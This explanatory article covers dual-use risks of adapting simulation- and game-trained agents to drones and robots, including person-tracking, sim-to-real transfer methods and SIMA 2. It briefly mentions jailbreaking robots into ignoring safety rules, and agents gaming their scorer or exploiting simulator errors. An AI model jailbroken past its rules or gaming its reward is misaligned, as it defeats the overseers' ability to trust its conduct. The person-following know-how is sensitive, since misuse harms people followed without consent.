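# Dual-use risks of adapting simulation-trained agents to physical robots and surveillance

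## What makes an agent trained in a virtual world dual-use?

An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives and acts in a place from a position inside it, such as a street or a video game level. Researchers train many of these agents in simulators, including video games, which compute how a virtual place responds to an agent's actions. Some of what the agents learn is then used in drones, legged robots and other machines. The skills are general, such as recognising a person from a description, avoiding obstacles and keeping a moving person or object in view. They are dual-use because people can use them to cause harm as well as for the good purposes their developers intended.

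A video game player might tell a computer-controlled teammate to find a person and stay near them. *F.A.C.U.L.* (2025) describes a companion that takes orders in ordinary language in a commercial first-person shooter. The software identifies which object or character the player means, then breaks the order into small actions for the companion to carry out.

A rescue team could give a drone the same instruction. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020) describes how drones would search a river. Firefighters mark a stretch of water, and several drones fly search patterns over it, each running a vision model on its own camera images. A drone that detects a likely victim with enough confidence raises an alert and switches to active tracking, which means moving the camera or the aircraft to keep a chosen target in view. In this mode, the drone navigates in three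 dimensions as the person moves, according to *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021). Meanwhile, a human commander checks the images and confirms the find, and a boat sets out.

That is a mission design, but physical trials support the search half of it. *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025) describes five autonomous flights by two drones over Učka mountain in Croatia in October 2024, during a treasure hunt with 84 volunteers, organisers included. Drone searches with human pilots are already routine in some countries. The Norwegian Red Cross took part in nearly 1,500 of them in 2025, according to *Disse bruker drone til å finne deg* (Trong-Johansen and Huse, 2026).

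The third user is a stalker. On the evening of 16 July 2026, police in Appiano, in the Italian province of South Tyrol, stopped a man who was using a drone to spy on his former partner from the countryside around her home. He had already received an official warning for stalking her, according to LaPresse's *Stalker spiava la ex con un drone* (2026). An earlier drone-stalking case, in Rockingham County, Virginia, ended in a conviction, as Police1 reported in *What happens when a drone stalks you?* (2025). LaPresse mentions no AI agent, so the South Tyrol case is evidence only that someone would want to use a drone this way. That an agent could do the flying is a small inference, since the man would give it the same instruction that the player and the rescue team gave.

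The usual performance measures for these agents don't distinguish between the three users. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Conditioned World Modeling for Embodied Visual Tracking*, tested a person-following agent on a benchmark that counts a run as a success if the robot ends it facing the target from one to three metres away. A second measure is the share of time steps in which the robot kept track of the target. Neither measure accounts for whether the target agreed to be followed. The human check in the river scenario is separate from the agent, so another operator can leave it out.

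A robot three metres behind someone is easy to notice, so it may suit a rescuer better than a stalker, but the following distance can be adjusted. In *UAV-Track VLA*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a drone agent to follow pedestrians from far away, and they name search and rescue among its uses. *Person Following by Autonomous Robots* (2018), a survey of the field, lists remote surveillance, rescue and the pursuit of a fleeing suspect in one sentence, and *StableTracker* (2025), on a drone that follows moving targets, gives photography and surveillance as applications.

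### How such an agent works

An embodied agent chooses its actions using a policy, a learned rule that turns what the agent observes into its next action. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on Minecraft and on games built in Roblox. Every 200 milliseconds, the policy receives the current screen image and an instruction, such as to shoot all the red targets, and outputs the mouse movement and key presses for the next 200 milliseconds. The policy is written as π(*a* | *g*, *o*), the probability of each action *a* given the instruction *g* and the observation *o*. Training adjusts the policy's parameters until it gives a high probability to the action a competent teacher took at each moment.

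A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes images and an instruction in words and outputs actions. Developers usually start with a model that has been pretrained (trained broadly on plentiful data) and then fine-tune it (train it for a shorter time on data from the task or robot they care about). Liu and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters, run it and retrain it.

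The drone agent in *UAV-Track VLA* was developed the same way. It is π0.5, an openly released robot model, fine-tuned on data from CARLA, a simulator of city traffic. The agent takes in the current camera frame and the three before it, a sentence describing whom or what to follow, and the drone's speed and turn rate. It outputs the drone's next 25 small movements and an estimate of the target's location. It succeeded in about 62% of attempts at the long-distance pedestrian tasks, all in the simulator.

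Some agents also contain a world model, a neural network that predicts what the agent would see after each action. This helps an agent follow a person who turns a corner or passes behind a van. The world model in *Motion Conditioned World Modeling* assigns probabilities to several routes the person might take and to how far along each route they will get in the next step. It then adjusts for the robot's own movement and turn to estimate the person's likely position relative to the robot a moment later, and uses that position to predict the visual features of the next camera frame. World models that generate whole scenes can also serve as simulators, and SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, placed Google DeepMind's game-playing agent in such scenes.

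### Why developers train in simulation

Simulated experience costs little to produce, and software can now generate it without a human player. Liu and colleagues used a coding agent, an AI system that writes programs, to build small games and a scripted teacher for each. The teacher reads the exact position of every character and obstacle from the game's memory, so it can play well without interpreting pictures. The software keeps only the runs in which the teacher completed the task. On two public benchmarks, a policy trained on the resulting 150 hours of labelled play beat earlier policies trained on thousands of hours of human play.

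Simulation's speed and repeatability are clearest where the same researchers worked both in simulation and with real hardware. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, asked AI models to steer a drone towards a named target, which in some tasks moved or was out of view at the start. In simulation, ten models flew 160 runs each, with identical starting positions. With a small real drone, the DJI Tello, the team completed 100 single-drone flights with five models. An observer had to judge distance and visibility during every flight, and when the team flew more than two Tellos at once, their wireless links interfered with each other.

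Success rates in simulation were loosely correlated with real ones across the 20 combinations of model and task (a rank correlation of 0.57, with five real flights per combination). Park and colleagues conclude that simulation can substitute for real flights at an early stage. That seems fair for ranking models, but less so for predicting how well any one of them will do.

The remaining reason is safety. A drone that crashes in a simulator breaks nothing, and a robot that runs into a virtual pedestrian hurts nobody. Simulation also lets a developer rehearse following a person at length before any real person has to agree to be followed. The benchmark on which Zhang, Yao and colleagues tested their person-following agent holds almost 26,000 episodes, with 100 humanoid avatars as the people.

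### Two senses of "dual-use"

*Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) traces the term "dual-use" to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which used it in the 1990s to stress that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. Arms control and export control specialists still use it in roughly that way, for technology with both civilian and military uses. The broader sense, which Righetti and Boulanin take from a 2010 article by John Forge, covers anything with a good or at least harmless primary purpose and a potentially harmful secondary one that its developers did not intend.

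From here on, "dual-use" has its broad sense. The narrow sense would exclude the man in South Tyrol, who had no military purpose. It would also include much that is harmless, and Righetti and Boulanin themselves caution that military use is not necessarily misuse.

Forge's broad definition is hard to apply to tracking agents because it requires that the developers did not intend the harmful use, and some developers name surveillance as an application. Much surveillance is lawful, such as an owner monitoring a warehouse, and a researcher who mentions surveillance may mean only that kind. The harmful use is limited to watching or following people who have not agreed to it and whom the operator has no right to watch. A tracking agent can therefore count as dual-use even if its developers advertise it for surveillance.

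### What passes from virtual to physical use

The trained weights, the data or maps, and the training method with its tools can each carry over from a virtual world to physical robots or surveillance. They require very different amounts of work to adapt.

Trained weights leave the least work for someone adapting an agent to a physical robot. Zhang, Yao and colleagues ran their policy on a Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog, without retraining it after simulation. They present this as a demonstration and give no success rate, so it shows that the transfer can work but gives little evidence of how often. That person still has to supply the robot, its camera, a computer fast enough to run the model, and a controller that turns the model's output into movement.

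The drone experiments illustrate those last items. The model marks a point in the camera image and outputs a distance. A rule-based controller converts these into a 3D direction, turns the aircraft and flies it a short way forward, and then the model receives a new image. This loop can fail if the model responds too slowly. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a commercial Google model, needed a median of 3.5 seconds per step in simulation. It often caught moving targets there but failed in all ten real flights with moving targets. A two-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues had fine-tuned for the task needed 0.6 seconds per step and succeeded in five of ten. Even the simulated targets moved at no more than 0.3 metres per second, far below walking pace.

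Someone who starts with only data needs a model and a training run as well as a robot. The dataset behind *UAV-Track VLA* contains about 890,000 simulated frames, matched with instructions and flight movements. Someone with a different drone could train on such a dataset after converting the recorded movements into commands their drone accepts. The data doesn't have to come from a drone. Park and colleagues fine-tuned their small model on public images with depth measurements, using rules to compute from them what a drone should do next. Maps are more limited, because a map of an invented city can't help a robot plan a route through a real place. A virtual copy of a real building could help a robot plan a route through that building, provided the person adapting the robot can work out where it is on the map and what has changed since the map was made.

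Of the things that can be reused, the method applies most widely but takes the most work to adapt. Liu and colleagues use a generated environment, a scripted teacher with full information about it, and a student that receives only images. This approach doesn't depend on a particular game, and they cite a parallel project that applies much the same idea to simulated robots. Anyone who wants to use it for a drone must find or build a simulator that resembles the drone, define the task, pay for the computing and then test the result in the air. A developer who publishes the method but keeps the model's weights private therefore blocks only the easiest route to reuse. The effort any reuse takes also depends on how mature the work is and in what form it is released, and Righetti and Boulanin give some weight to this point.

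### Kinds of harm

*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) sorts the risks of physical AI systems into physical, informational, economic and social risks. Its single category for privacy violations, under informational risks, covers two situations worth distinguishing.

In deliberate surveillance, an operator uses an agent to find, watch or follow someone who has not agreed to it. A delivery or household robot can also record people without any ill intent, because it has to record its surroundings to do its job. Those recordings include bystanders, who neither own nor operate the robot. Perlo and colleagues point out that a security camera gathers images from a fixed spot, whereas a robot carries its sensors from place to place, including into private rooms. A ban on stalking would not prevent this incidental recording, because the robot's owner is not stalking anyone. The recordings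 can also be used for deliberate surveillance. Perlo and colleagues warn that officials or company insiders with access to a robot's data could use it to follow people's movements around the clock.

Physical harm is a separate risk, relevant here only where it draws on the same skills. An agent that can stay two metres from a moving person has most of the skills it needs to hit that person. In the benchmark Zhang, Yao and colleagues used to test their follower, a run ends in failure if the robot collides with its target, but an attacker would count that collision as a success. Perlo and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers got AI-controlled robots to ignore their safety rules by wording requests cleverly, which is known as jailbreaking. They also expect accidents, caused in part by the reality gap, meaning the differences between simulator and world that make a transferred policy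 perform worse on a physical machine.

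## How does a controller trained in simulation come to work on a real robot?

Engineers usually train a controller in simulation for one known kind of robot, such as a racing drone, a four-legged robot or a wheeled household robot. Because they know the robot's body in advance, they can model it closely. They build a simulator, write a scoring rule for the task and let a policy improve by trial and error. Many also vary the simulator during training so that the policy doesn't depend on its details, and some train a second policy to imitate the first using less information. They then test the policy on the real robot and use the measurements to correct the simulator.

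### One drone, step by step

In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) followed most of these steps with Swift, a drone that races through seven square gates on a 75-metre lap. Swift estimates its position using its onboard camera and motion sensors and a map of the track.

The simulator computes how the drone's position, orientation and speed change under the forces from its propellers and the air. The team estimated the air forces from real flights on the same track because these forces are hard to calculate from physical laws. The simulator also models the flight software that turns the policy's commands into motor signals, and the battery, because the motors turn more slowly as its voltage drops.

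The scoring rule, or reward, gives the policy a number at every time step. Swift's reward rose when the drone moved closer to the next gate, kept its camera pointed at that gate and flew smoothly, and it fell sharply after a crash. Because the reward sets the agent's purpose, the same procedure could train a drone for active tracking by rewarding it for keeping a person in view.

In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions, and training raises the probability of those that led to more reward than expected. A second network, the critic, provides this expectation by estimating the reward still to come. Swift trained with 100 simulated drones in parallel for a total of 100 million time steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation.

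Next, the team flew the policy on the real track for about 50 seconds while a motion-capture system measured the drone's exact position. They compared these measurements with the simulator's predictions and with the drone's own estimates of its position. They used the differences to build two statistical models of the errors, added these to the simulator, and trained the policy for another 20 million steps. This was very little data, but it came from the same track where Swift would race, and the team needed special equipment to collect it.

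Swift then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions: five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Its best time was half a second faster than the best human time. Collisions caused eight of its ten losses, and it lost the other two because it flew too slowly. Swift relied on the track looking as it had during training, so a change in lighting could make it fail, while the human pilots coped with such changes.

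### Where simulator and world differ

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the reality gap, meaning the differences between a simulator and the world, from the performance gap, meaning the difference between a policy's average reward in simulation and in the world. Engineers can't close the reality gap completely because no simulator copies the world exactly, but a policy that tolerates the differences can perform equally well in both places. A policy can also score highly in simulation by exploiting an error in the simulated physics, and then fail on the robot.

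One obstacle is that rendered rooms differ from photographed ones in texture, lighting and noise, and a neural network can come to rely on any of these. Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, measured the effect on networks that mark which pixels belong to which object. On a scale from 0 to 1, a network trained on simulated homes scored 0.45 on simulated images but only 0.10 on real ones. A network trained on real photographs dropped less, from 0.50 on real images to 0.35 on simulated ones. A robot crossing a house interprets many images in a row, so the errors accumulate.

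Developers can avoid much of this by giving the policy something simpler than a colour image. A depth image records how far away each point is, without wallpaper or lamplight, and a simulator can calculate those distances from the geometry of the room. A segmentation mask records only which pixels belong to an object such as a racing gate, and an overhead map records only where the walls and objects are. All three leave out the details that simulators get wrong and keep what the robot needs for the task. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier projects as evidence that depth maps leave a smaller reality gap than colour images.

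However, depth readings have their own errors. *Physical AI* (2026) lists missing readings on shiny and transparent surfaces. Gervet and colleagues used a simulator that assumed perfect depth. When they tested robots in real homes, depth errors caused five of the best system's six failures, with mirrors and television screens among the sources of error.

Differences in dynamics, meaning how things move and respond to forces, are harder to see. Simulators usually treat robot limbs as rigid, although real ones bend and vibrate. Battery voltage drops under load, joints wear, and the simulator may have the wrong value for a mass or for friction. Aljalbout and colleagues single out contact as a major source of error, because real surfaces deform and switch between sticking and slipping. Such errors matter less for drones, which touch nothing in normal flight, than for robot hands or for walking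 robots, which touch the ground at every step. People are hard to simulate too. Most simulators move them along preset paths with a few basic reactions, and a policy may learn to exploit this. A robot trained to follow simulated people has had little practice with someone who turns round or tries to get away.

A real robot always acts on old information because its camera takes time to capture an image, its computer takes time to process it, and its motors take time to respond. Swift's delay from sensing to action was about 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert human pilots. At 20 metres per second, a drone travels 80 centimetres in that time. A policy trained without any delay would start each turn 80 centimetres too late, then correct for an error that had already changed.

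*Physical AI* adds two gaps that are easier to miss. Training may not have covered the rooms, objects and starting positions the robot encounters. The simulator's definition of success may also be wrong, for example if it counts a part as correctly inserted when it has reached the right depth but would not stay in place. More realistic images would help with neither gap, so engineers have to find out which one they face before changing anything.

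### Domain randomisation

Engineers can make a simulator more exact, or they can vary it so widely during training that the real world looks like one more variation, which is called domain randomisation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues used domain randomisation in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017) to train a network to locate simple blocks on a table. For every simulated image, they gave all surfaces random colours and deliberately unrealistic patterns, and randomised the lights, the camera's position and angle, the number of other objects on the table, and the image noise.

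On 480 real webcam pictures, the network was off by about 1.5 centimetres on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation. That was accurate enough for a robot arm to pick blocks out of clutter. But the network only located objects on a table of known height and didn't choose the robot's actions, so the experiment is evidence about vision, not control.

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, applied the idea to physics. Their robot arm had to push a puck to a chosen spot, and they randomised 95 quantities, including the mass of each part of the arm, the friction of the puck and the time between actions. They trained the policy to maximise its average reward over all these variations:

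```
π* = argmax_π  E_{μ ~ ρ} [ E_{τ ~ p(τ | π, μ)} [ Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) ] ]
```

It is easiest to read from the right:

- *s_t* is the state of the simulated world at time step *t*, *a_t* is the policy's action, and *r*(*s_t*, *a_t*) is the reward for that step. The sign Σ adds up the rewards over one run.
- τ is everything that happens in a run, from the first state to the last. The probability of a particular run, *p*(τ | π, μ), depends on the policy π and on the simulator's settings μ.
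- μ is the list of settings, such as masses and delays. The trainer draws a new list for each run from the distribution ρ, which says which values are possible and how likely each one is.
- E stands for an average. The inner average covers runs with the same settings, and the outer one covers different settings.
- argmax picks the policy with the highest overall average, and π* is that policy.

The formula does not include the real robot's true settings. The method relies on those settings being within or near the range that ρ covers.

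Suppose a racing drone weighs 220 grams according to its data sheet. An engineer draws its simulated mass from between 209 and 231 grams, 5% either way, and its camera delay from between 0 and 40 milliseconds. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) used these ranges for a drone of this weight in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, but applied the delay to the drone's commands instead of a camera.

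A policy trained only on a simulated 220-gram drone can learn to hover with a fixed thrust of 2.16 newtons. An otherwise identical 231-gram drone needs 2.27 newtons, so with the old thrust it sinks 23 centimetres in the first second. If the mass changes from one simulated flight to the next, no fixed thrust works, and the policy has to learn to adjust the thrust based on the drone's height.

We now add the delay and compare two policies. One cuts close to the edge of each gate and the other takes a wider line. The scores are invented, with 10 for a fast finish and 0 for a crash.

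| Simulator settings | Close line | Wide line |
|---|---|---|
| 209 g, no delay | 10 | 8 |
| 231 g, no delay | 10 | 8 |
| 209 g, 40 ms delay | 0 | 8 |
| 231 g, 40 ms delay | 0 | 7 |
| Average | 5 | 7.75 |

If the simulator always set the mass at 220 grams and the delay at zero, training would favour the close line, and a real drone with a slow camera would crash. The wide line does better on average across the four variations, so training with randomisation favours it, even though it is slower in good conditions.

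A policy with memory can avoid part of that drawback. A heavy drone speeds up less than a light one under the same thrust, so remembering its recent motion can help a policy estimate its mass. Peng and colleagues gave their policy a memory for this reason. They kept each mass fixed throughout a run so that the policy could infer it, and varied the time between actions at every step. On the real robot arm, the policy performed about as well as it had in simulation.

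Engineers who use randomisation still need to measure the real robot. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes the usual practice of calibrating the simulator against the real machine, then randomising around the calibrated values. Because training rewards good average performance across the randomised settings, the policy can still fail badly under a rare combination of them.

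### A teacher that sees more than the robot can

A simulator holds the exact position of every object, the friction of the floor and the mass of the robot, while a real robot has only its sensors. Developers can still use the hidden information by training a teacher and a student, as in the games described earlier.

The game teachers were scripts, but here the teacher is a policy that learns by reinforcement learning, which is comparatively quick because the simulator doesn't have to draw images for it. The student receives only sensor data. In a common version called DAgger, the student acts in the simulator, and at each moment the software records what the teacher would have done. Training then adjusts the student to match those actions, and the cycle repeats. The student does the acting because a competent teacher rarely makes mistakes, so a student that had only watched the teacher would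 not know how to recover from its own.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Horizon*, trained a simulated humanoid this way to carry objects around cluttered rooms. The teacher moved two objects in sequence and succeeded in more than 80% of attempts at each stage. The student had to do the same using only colour or depth images from the robot's viewpoint and an instruction, such as to carry the laptop to the desk. The team reports that the student kept the teacher's ability to move several objects in sequence. They worked only in simulation and present use on physical robots as a future possibility.

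The student can't copy everything the teacher does. If the teacher steps around a chair outside the camera's view, the student can't predict that step from the image. At best, it can learn to be careful or to remember where the chair was.

Other methods use hidden information differently. Kaufmann and colleagues, like Peng and colleagues before them, gave it to the critic, which is used in training but not on the robot. *SkyDreamer* describes a drone whose policy includes a world model trained to reconstruct the hidden state from segmentation masks and motor and gyroscope readings. In flight, it estimates the drone's position, the angle of its camera and the highest speed its motors can still reach. In real flights, the drone adjusted its path as the battery drained. Engineers can also read these estimates, which makes failures easier to explain.

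### Finding objects in real homes

In the most informative comparison of methods, Gervet and colleagues tested three systems on a wheeled robot in six homes that were new to it. The robot had to look for a chair, a couch, a potted plant, a toilet, a television or a bed. Each system made 60 attempts, and the tests took 45 hours in total.

The end-to-end system was a single neural network that turned camera and depth images into movements. In the modular system, an object detector trained on real photographs labelled objects in the camera images, and software placed the labels on a map. A policy trained in simulation on scanned homes then chose where to look next, and an ordinary route planner drove the robot there. The classical system replaced only the policy, using a fixed rule that sent the robot to the nearest unexplored area regardless of where a couch was likely to be.

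| System | Success in simulation | Success in real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end, best version in simulation | 77% | 0 of 10 attempts, in one home |
| End-to-end, version used in all six homes | 48% | 23% |

The paper's summary reports that end-to-end learning fell from 77% in simulation to 23% in real homes, but those figures come from two different policies. The team trained four versions and tried each ten times in one real home. The version that scored 77% in simulation failed every time. The version that did best, with three successes, had the lowest simulation score, 48%. The team then tested that version in all six homes, where it scored 23%. The paper's conclusion still holds, but the comparison between versions is more worrying. The changes that raised the simulation score, such as training the vision network on simulated images,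 made the robot no better in the real home and often worse. A developer choosing by simulation score alone would have picked the version that failed every real trial.

The modular system did better in real homes than in simulation because the scanned homes had faults. More than half of its failures in simulation came from mislabelled objects, often because the scan had made them unrecognisable. Mislabelling caused no failures in the real homes. The modular system's lead over the classical system is less certain, since it rests on six more successes out of 60, and both systems succeeded nine times out of ten in the one home that the team also copied into the simulator.

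More recent work also uses vision components trained on real images. In *Relation Before Action*, Zhang, Gao and Xu (2026) trained a navigation world model on three collections of virtual indoor scenes and tested it, with its weights unchanged, on recordings from a real robot. The model processes images with V-JEPA 2.1, a network pretrained on video. They report better predictions than an earlier method, and they also tried their navigation system on physical robots. The question of how far such models' skills carry over applies to those trained in video games as well as in scanned rooms.

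### Drone racing since Swift

Swift had raced on a track where its developers could measure everything. But in April 2025, the organisers of a competition in Abu Dhabi banned outside positioning systems and precise measurement of the track, and supplied the drones, each with a single camera. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team from Delft University of Technology won the main time trial and then beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) calls this the first time that an AI-controlled drone beat a human pilot in an international competition, though it dates the race to November.

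The Delft drone's best time for two laps was 16.56 seconds, and it reached about 100 kilometres per hour. The three champions have no finishing times in their heats against it, which suggests that they crashed. The drone has no time for the final either. Two of the champions finished other heats in 19.71 and 20.74 seconds, so the drone was clearly faster, but part of its success came from staying in the air while its opponents took risks.

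The controller is a very small neural network, with three layers of 64 units. It runs on the drone's flight controller and sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. The team trained it in simulation with most physical quantities randomised by 30% to 50%, and did not retrain it on flight data. Kaufmann and colleagues had found randomisation inadequate, because a policy trained that way could not complete a single lap once the simulated physics or position estimates became realistic. But they ran that comparison in simulation, with their own version of randomisation, so the physical result from Abu Dhabi deserves more weight.

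The team still used real data. The network that detects gates learned from 3,500 synthetic images and 500 real ones, and after a crash the team used the drone's footage to work out its camera's new angle. They also flew several versions of the controller and chose among them.

A simulator can predict a drone's speed more accurately than its crash rate. When Bahnam and colleagues compared the same controllers in simulation and on a real track, the average lap times closely matched. In simulation, every version also completed about 90% of its flights. On the real track, the slowest and most cautious version completed 88% of 43 flights, but the one that won the time trial completed only five of seven. Both of its crashes happened because hard manoeuvres pushed the motion sensor beyond its range, causing errors in the drone's estimate of its position that the simulator left out.

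Other results from the same period were more modest than this victory. The third-placed team in the time trial, which describes its system in *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), needed 36.8 seconds with the same kind of drone. In *On Your Own* (2025), where the drone also flew without external positioning, the human pilot was faster, with a best lap of 5.04 seconds against the drone's 5.60. Many more people are now working on the problem. Brejlová, in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, reports on a Czech team that finished in the top ten out of thousands in a race for identical drones with one camera and no GPS.

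The Delft drone could not detect other aircraft, and it flew into one when four AI drones raced together. Geles and colleagues addressed that problem by training each drone against a changing set of opponents, including earlier versions of itself. With four such drones on the track, the policy completed about 90% of the race on average in simulation and 91% in 12 real trials. When three of them raced a Swiss champion, they completed 92% and he completed 58%. The policy had never flown against a human or trained on real flights. However, 42 cameras around the room tracked the positions of each drone and its opponents, and a desktop computer did the calculations. The result therefore shows that flight control can transfer from simulation to real drones when an external system tracks their positions.

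Geles and colleagues discourage any application that could harm people, and Bahnam and colleagues write that such speeds "immediately suggest military applications".

### What transfers without real-world training

Control of the robot's body transfers best. A policy trained only in simulation can fly a real drone at racing speed, as long as it receives a good estimate of the drone's position. Walking also transfers well. Aljalbout and colleagues say that simulators running thousands of robots at once on graphics processors have led to very robust walking by four-legged robots over difficult ground and, more recently, to control of two-legged robots. A policy that decides where to explore also transfers when it works from a map, as it did in the six homes.

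Controllers that rely on colour vision mostly don't transfer without help from real images. The successful systems used real photographs, reduced the image to a mask or a map, or did both. The person-following robot dog described earlier may be an exception. Results for handling objects are mixed. Aljalbout and colleagues list successes in assembly and skilled hand movements but still count contact among the open problems. The humanoid that carries one object after another has so far done so only in simulation.

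None of the racing drones could fly down an unfamiliar street. The Delft drone needs a map of the track and works out its position from square gates of known size. A drone that followed a person outdoors would need another way to locate itself and to avoid obstacles. Racing results are weak evidence of how well it would do either.

The weakness in vision is a smaller obstacle to misuse than it may seem. Gervet and colleagues solved it with a ready-made detector trained on a public collection of ordinary photographs, in which people are a labelled category. Someone who wanted a robot to find people could combine a body controller trained in simulation with a detector trained on real photographs, without waiting for simulated images to improve.

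## Do skills learned from video games carry over to robots?

The robots described so far learned in simulators that engineers built to model a particular robot. Commercial video games do not model robots. The player controls a virtual body with a keyboard and mouse, and the game handles its balance, footing and grip. But there are vast amounts of recorded gameplay, which capture what players see in a 3D scene, what they choose to do and what happens as a result.

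Training on gameplay seems to help robots modestly. In three projects, models that trained on gameplay before robot data succeeded more often than models that trained on robot data alone. Most of the tests ran in simulation, and the physical tests were small. All the models also needed demonstrations from the robot they would control, whether real or simulated.

### How SIMA 2 learns to play

SIMA 2, Google DeepMind's game-playing agent, follows instructions in many different games. It is a fine-tuned version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a fast model generally less capable than Gemini Pro. It receives the instruction and a stream of screen images, but no hidden information such as the exact positions of objects. It writes its actions as text, which software converts into key presses, mouse clicks and mouse movements. It can also write replies to the user and notes to itself. When a user told it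 to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it wrote that this meant the red house and then walked there.

Most of the training data came from paid participants who played the games. Some played freely and described afterwards what they had done. Others worked in pairs, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. The pairs were useful because the instruction came before the action, as it does when someone uses the agent. Gemini Pro then added reasoning and dialogue to a small number of good recordings, because people don't usually write down their thoughts while playing.

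After learning to imitate these recordings, SIMA 2 trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each completed task. A task consisted of a saved moment in a game, an instruction and a program that checked whether the agent had succeeded.

In an unfamiliar game, nobody has written tasks or programs to check them, so the SIMA Team used other Gemini models instead. One proposes a task that looks achievable from the agent's current position. SIMA 2 attempts it, and another model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 then trains on these scored attempts.

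The team tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. At first, the agent succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score passed that of people who had played ASKA for hours. However, the model that gave these scores had also supplied the training signal, so the agent may partly have learned to do what that model scores highly. Better evidence comes from a test in which people gave the instructions. An agent that had practised on tasks Gemini chose built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original SIMA 2.

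### From familiar games to photorealistic worlds

In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players. Those players had the same time limits as the agent, some as short as three seconds, and people did better without them. SIMA 2 was weaker at combat and gathering resources. The SIMA Team gives the example of hunting a deer, which may run away, so that the agent has to chase it and make split-second decisions. A robot pursuing a person who didn't want to be followed would face a similar problem.

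Without this training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at only 3.2% of the tasks and Gemini Pro at 7.0%, even though the team put considerable work into the prompts. Broad knowledge from text and images was therefore not enough for acting in a 3D world, at least in the models of 2025.

Game training alone was not enough either. SIMA 1 had also learned from human play, but in Minecraft, which neither agent had trained on, it managed only two of 50 types of task, while SIMA 2 managed 26. In ASKA, SIMA 1 had trouble recognising a campfire drawn in a new style, while SIMA 2 spotted one in the distance and went to check it. The most likely explanation is that SIMA 2 learned how to act from games, and that its ability to recognise campfires in different styles came from Gemini. The agents' training also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't establish this.

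People also find unfamiliar games hard. On their first attempts, players new to both games completed about 19% of sampled Minecraft tasks and 32% of sampled ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team suggests that its agent is approaching this level, but warns against a direct comparison. People tended to fail by running out of time, whereas the agent tended to fail by exploring badly.

The test closest to reality used Genie 3, a world model that generates a scene from a description or an image and updates it as the user presses keys. The team generated photorealistic streets and landscapes, and SIMA 2 could walk to particular places in them although it had trained only in games and research simulators. The team presents these first trials as examples and gives no success rate. The team then let SIMA 2 practise tasks in the urban scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly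 all of the urban tasks and on most tasks in the natural scenes, where it had not practised.

This is evidence that an agent can cope with realistic images after learning from unrealistic ones. But Genie 3's scenes still respond to a keyboard and mouse, and the agent doesn't have to deal with a real camera, motors or battery. The SIMA Team did not test SIMA 2 on any physical robot, but suggests that such an agent might eventually control one through a keyboard and mouse. At a press briefing, Frederic Besse of Google DeepMind described agents that work inside robots as the project's end goal, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

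The keyboard idea is plausible because many drones and robot dogs accept simple commands such as "forward" and "turn left", much as a game character does. A controller trained in a simulator could turn those commands into leg or propeller movements, as it does for the robots in the previous section. The game-trained agent would then only have to choose where to go. This is an inference from two separate lines of work, and SIMA 2's short memory and trouble with precise movements would still be obstacles.

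Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, was open-minded about SIMA 2's potential for robotics. He said that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games", as quoted in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. He may have meant that the real world is easier because gravity and doors work much the same in every building, while every game has its own menus, controls and rules. It may be harder because a robot must move its own joints, and a fall down the stairs can't be undone by reloading a saved game.

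### Inferring key presses from video

Gameplay recordings can also be used to pretrain a model that will later control a robot. For *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) first recorded the screens and the keyboard and mouse input of 14 people, who produced 335 hours of play in 31 games within a month. They compare this with DROID, a robot dataset of similar size that took 50 people at 13 institutions a year to collect.

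Far more gameplay is available on YouTube, but those videos don't include the player's key presses. To recover them, the team trained an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action that someone took from what happened before and after it. The difference from a policy is small when written down:

```
policy:                  P(a_t | o_1, ..., o_t,     a_1, ..., a_{t-1})
inverse dynamics model:  P(a_t | o_1, ..., o_{t+τ}, a_1, ..., a_{t-1})
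```

Here *a_t* is the player's action at time *t*, and *o_t* is the screen image at that time. Both models use the earlier images and actions, and the inverse dynamics model also uses the images from the next τ milliseconds. The team set τ to 100.

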